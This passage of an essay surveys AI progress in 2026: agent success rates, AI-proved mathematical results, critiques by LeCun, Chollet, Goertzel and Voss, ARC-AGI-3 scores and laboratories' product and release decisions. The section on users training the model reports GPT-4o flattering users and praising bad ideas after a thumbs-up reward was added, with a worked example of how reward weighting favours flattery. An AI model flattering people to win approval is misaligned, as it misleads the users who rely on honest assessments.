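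AI agents also perform less well inside the companies than on METR's tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. This also suggests that the "research intern" often fails at tasks much shorter than a few days. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared the companies' data with benchmark extrapolations at a stricter 80% success rate. The extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

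This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend METR's curve. It is a weaker objection to METR's finding about Anthropic, which is about how fast the models improved overall and so already includes any time researchers lost to failed tasks. A tool that fails half the time can still be very useful if its failures waste little time and are easy to spot.

### What the mathematics shows

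In autumn 2026 language models proved results that mathematicians had pursued for decades. Three of them give an idea of the range:

- On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as a large class of problems that nobody can solve quickly. In Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, says the proof invents a completely new construction.
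- In November OpenAI proved that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*<sup>2.25</sup> steps and no fewer. Andreas Maier's article on the result explains that people had got the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and that many expected the final answer to be 2.
- On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, its axis stays where it is. The problem asks whether every transformation of a certain kind, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, must also keep some smaller part of the space within itself. Anthropic's model constructed one that does not.

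Doing one difficult thing well is weak evidence of general intelligence, as Deep Blue showed with chess. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that it solved or made progress on 372. That is only about 9%, but a specialist who did as well in one field would be famous, and these problems came from many fields. This is better evidence of general intelligence than Deep Blue's chess, because nobody wrote a separate program for each problem.

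But the results all come from mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line, so they are little evidence of the sort of judgement that METR found lacking. They still make it hard to argue that language models can only repeat or slightly rearrange what people have written.

### LeCun's off-ramp

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to build world models at AMI Labs, once called language models an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI. He has given two main reasons.

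One is that errors build up over a long answer, as they do over the steps of a long job. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is:

*P* = (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, but one of 10,000 tokens almost never is. The formula is correct if errors are irreversible, but a coding assistant that runs its program can notice a mistake and go back. If it catches and repairs 99% of its errors, the 10,000-token answer is correct 90% of the time. METR's 27-hour tasks involve far more than 10,000 tokens, so models must be correcting a large share of their mistakes.

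LeCun's other reason is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, or about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes in total. That is about as much as all the text in a large language model's training data. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because nobody writes this down. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering questions about this example.

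The example was poor, but the broader point has held up better. Writing proofs and computer programs doesn't require dealing with friction or picking up objects. A model could do very well on all of METR's tests and still be unable to clear a table.

At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would use language models of the current type, at least as the central part of an AI system. In the first two years, language models have instead become much more central. LeCun has not changed his mind, and AMI Labs is a billion-dollar venture based on his view.

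### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of reasoning, told Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He said that OpenAI had stopped publishing its best research and other laboratories had followed, and that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", leaving other approaches short of money and people.

Chollet's claim that OpenAI delayed AGI is difficult to test, because nobody can rerun the years since 2020 without OpenAI. His complaint about secrecy is clearly accurate, and Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's report is a good example. His complaint about money looks weaker now that laboratories like AMI and Ineffable Intelligence have raised billions to try other approaches. Goertzel, who might be expected to agree with Chollet, points out in Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI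 Even FASTER* that nobody with large resources seriously tried to build AGI until ChatGPT appeared. If so, language models attracted most of the resources that they used up.

Chollet's tests provide clearer evidence about the technology. Each early ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Chollet designed the puzzles so that remembering old answers would not help, and language models did very badly on them. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares, must work out by experiment what the moves do and what counts as winning, and loses points for using more moves than a person would.

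The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). A harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes on the model's moves and stores its notes.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
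| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness that preserves its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, harness that preserves its earlier reasoning | 100% |

AI systems now solve most of the older grid puzzles too. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in the annual competition, where programs run offline on limited hardware, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

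ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it learns these games efficiently by that standard, but "any skill" is a far broader requirement than a set of games. It achieved this efficiency by writing the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and planning with them. That looks a lot like a world model, which LeCun thinks language models lack, although a grid of 16 colours is much simpler than a physical environment such as a kitchen.

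In 2025, Chollet cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five because models had begun to adapt to new problems.

### Goertzel and Voss on what is missing

Goertzel sees a larger role for language models in AGI than LeCun does, who calls them an off-ramp, but he doesn't consider them the main route. He told Shapira that they could serve an AGI as "an amazing knowledge oracle", with something else doing the central thinking. He expects AGI in 2029, give or take a few years.

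Zeng and colleagues' results partly support the idea that the other parts matter. In their harness, a model writes each game's mechanism as a working program, tests it against what happens, and uses it to plan. The harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set of ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model's weights. Simon Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, also concluded that the best results came from combining many parts. But two months after the harness appeared, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a different set of games with little more than a notebook, so a better model did much of what the harness had done. Goertzel would predict the opposite if the model were only a minor component.

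He also said that language models lack creativity and shallowly recombine their training data. That interview came before the autumn's mathematical results. A completely new construction for the Unique Games Conjecture does not fit his description, so he seems to have been wrong, at least about creativity in mathematics.

His strongest objection, which Voss shares, is that a language model stops learning once its weights are frozen, whereas a person's brain keeps changing while it works. Voss still thinks this prevents language models from ever becoming AGI, because an AGI must check new knowledge and connect it to what it already knows as it goes along.

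The ARC competition shows how far a system can get without changing its weights. Frieder's agents make a few moves at a time to test their guesses about a game. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files, which they consult later. The agents scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using an open model that had never trained on the test games. They check new knowledge and build on it, which is much of what Voss asks for, but they store it in files rather than in the model's weights. Files are enough for a game that takes a few hours. For a job that takes a person ten years to learn, they might become too long to read and too detailed to write, and no benchmark yet tests this.

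The software around the model can also be useful beyond its original purpose. Frieder's agents run on Codex, which OpenAI developed as a coding agent and gave the same name as its 2021 model. It turned out to be a good way to explore unfamiliar games, whereas Voss's rules for selling flowers had no such second use.

### What the market neglects

Goertzel thinks the gap in learning persists because of commercial pressure, since a frozen model with a separate memory store is the fastest way to a better product. He told Digital Disruption about predictive coding, a way to train neural networks that lets each artificial neuron adjust separately, whereas standard training adjusts the whole network together. A system trained this way might be able to keep learning while people use it. Researchers have published promising results on small networks, but he says no big technology company has a group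 trying to scale it up. He calls this an innovator's dilemma, because a company with a profitable method has a strong incentive to keep improving it.

This may be unfair to the companies, which do not announce everything they work on, and Goertzel's own team is trying to scale up the neglected method. But his argument also applies to a company that takes AGI very seriously. If the current method makes models twice as good in a year, a researcher who wants computers for an unproven method has to explain why those computers would not be more useful for the current one. Faster progress with the current method makes it harder to justify switching to another, even if it cannot reach AGI.

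### When users train the model

Customers' ratings can also change the model directly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check.

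Suppose, for example, that an honest answer gets 8 points for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If approval counts a quarter as much as quality, the honest answer wins by 9.25 to 8.25. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 15 to 13, and training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI's trials with users had gone well, as one would expect if people enjoy flattery.

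This is worse than Voss's rules in one way, because it changes the model itself rather than a layer that engineers can remove. It also makes the model less useful for research, since a scientist needs to be told when an experiment is badly designed. But OpenAI could go back to the earlier version within days. The pressure also depends on what the company sells. A programmer may like being complimented, but will cancel the subscription if the code does not run. The growth of coding assistants has therefore probably brought what customers want closer to what researchers need.

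### Video, shopping and advertisements

OpenAI has had to decide how to divide its computers among its products. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 came out, Altman told staff to delay work on advertising and on shopping and health agents, and to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI still began testing advertisements on some American users in February 2026. It also retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT that month, when only about one user in a thousand still chose it each day.

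In March, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, a video app it had launched less than six months earlier. It also dropped the first version of a checkout inside ChatGPT and left payment to the shops. Press reports at the time attributed the changes to a shortage of computing power and a decision to focus on coding and business customers.

The choices make sense if computing power is the scarcest resource. Generating a video takes a lot of it, and many of Sora's users paid nothing. Advertisements earn money from answers OpenAI would produce anyway. Coding agents use a lot of computing power too, but they bring in revenue and help with the research.

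OpenAI dropped Sora as a product but kept the research, and Sora's researchers moved on to simulating the physical world for robots. If LeCun is right that AGI needs a model of the physical world, the research was more valuable than the product.

### Models that nobody can buy

For a few years a laboratory's best model was usually its newest product, or would be within months, but that is less true now. The OpenAI model behind October's mathematical results was not on sale, and neither was the model Anthropic used for the invariant subspace problem. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue from public models alone that progress has hardly accelerated, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included.

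A laboratory may keep a model to itself because the model could be dangerous in the wrong hands or too expensive to run for millions of people. Recursive self-improvement adds a commercial reason. If a model makes the laboratory's own researchers ten times faster, selling it to a competitor may not be good business.

Amodei has given safety as his reason for slowing down. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that commercial incentives could make its risks worse. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before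 using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continues.

In the same essay he called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had told investors that its business depended on closing the loop. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants AI to do much of its research under human control and its rivals to face the same limits. They would be hard to reconcile if a competitor refused to accept those limits.

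The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay in training will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Researchers can keep making progress with the models they already have, so they lose far less than six weeks of progress.

The pause on releases could cost Anthropic more, since most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old. If the pause lasts well into 2027, customers will be paying for ageing models while the research they fund produces better ones they cannot use. Anthropic would then be a little like Safe Superintelligence, with its most important work unreleased, but it would also have an existing business at risk.
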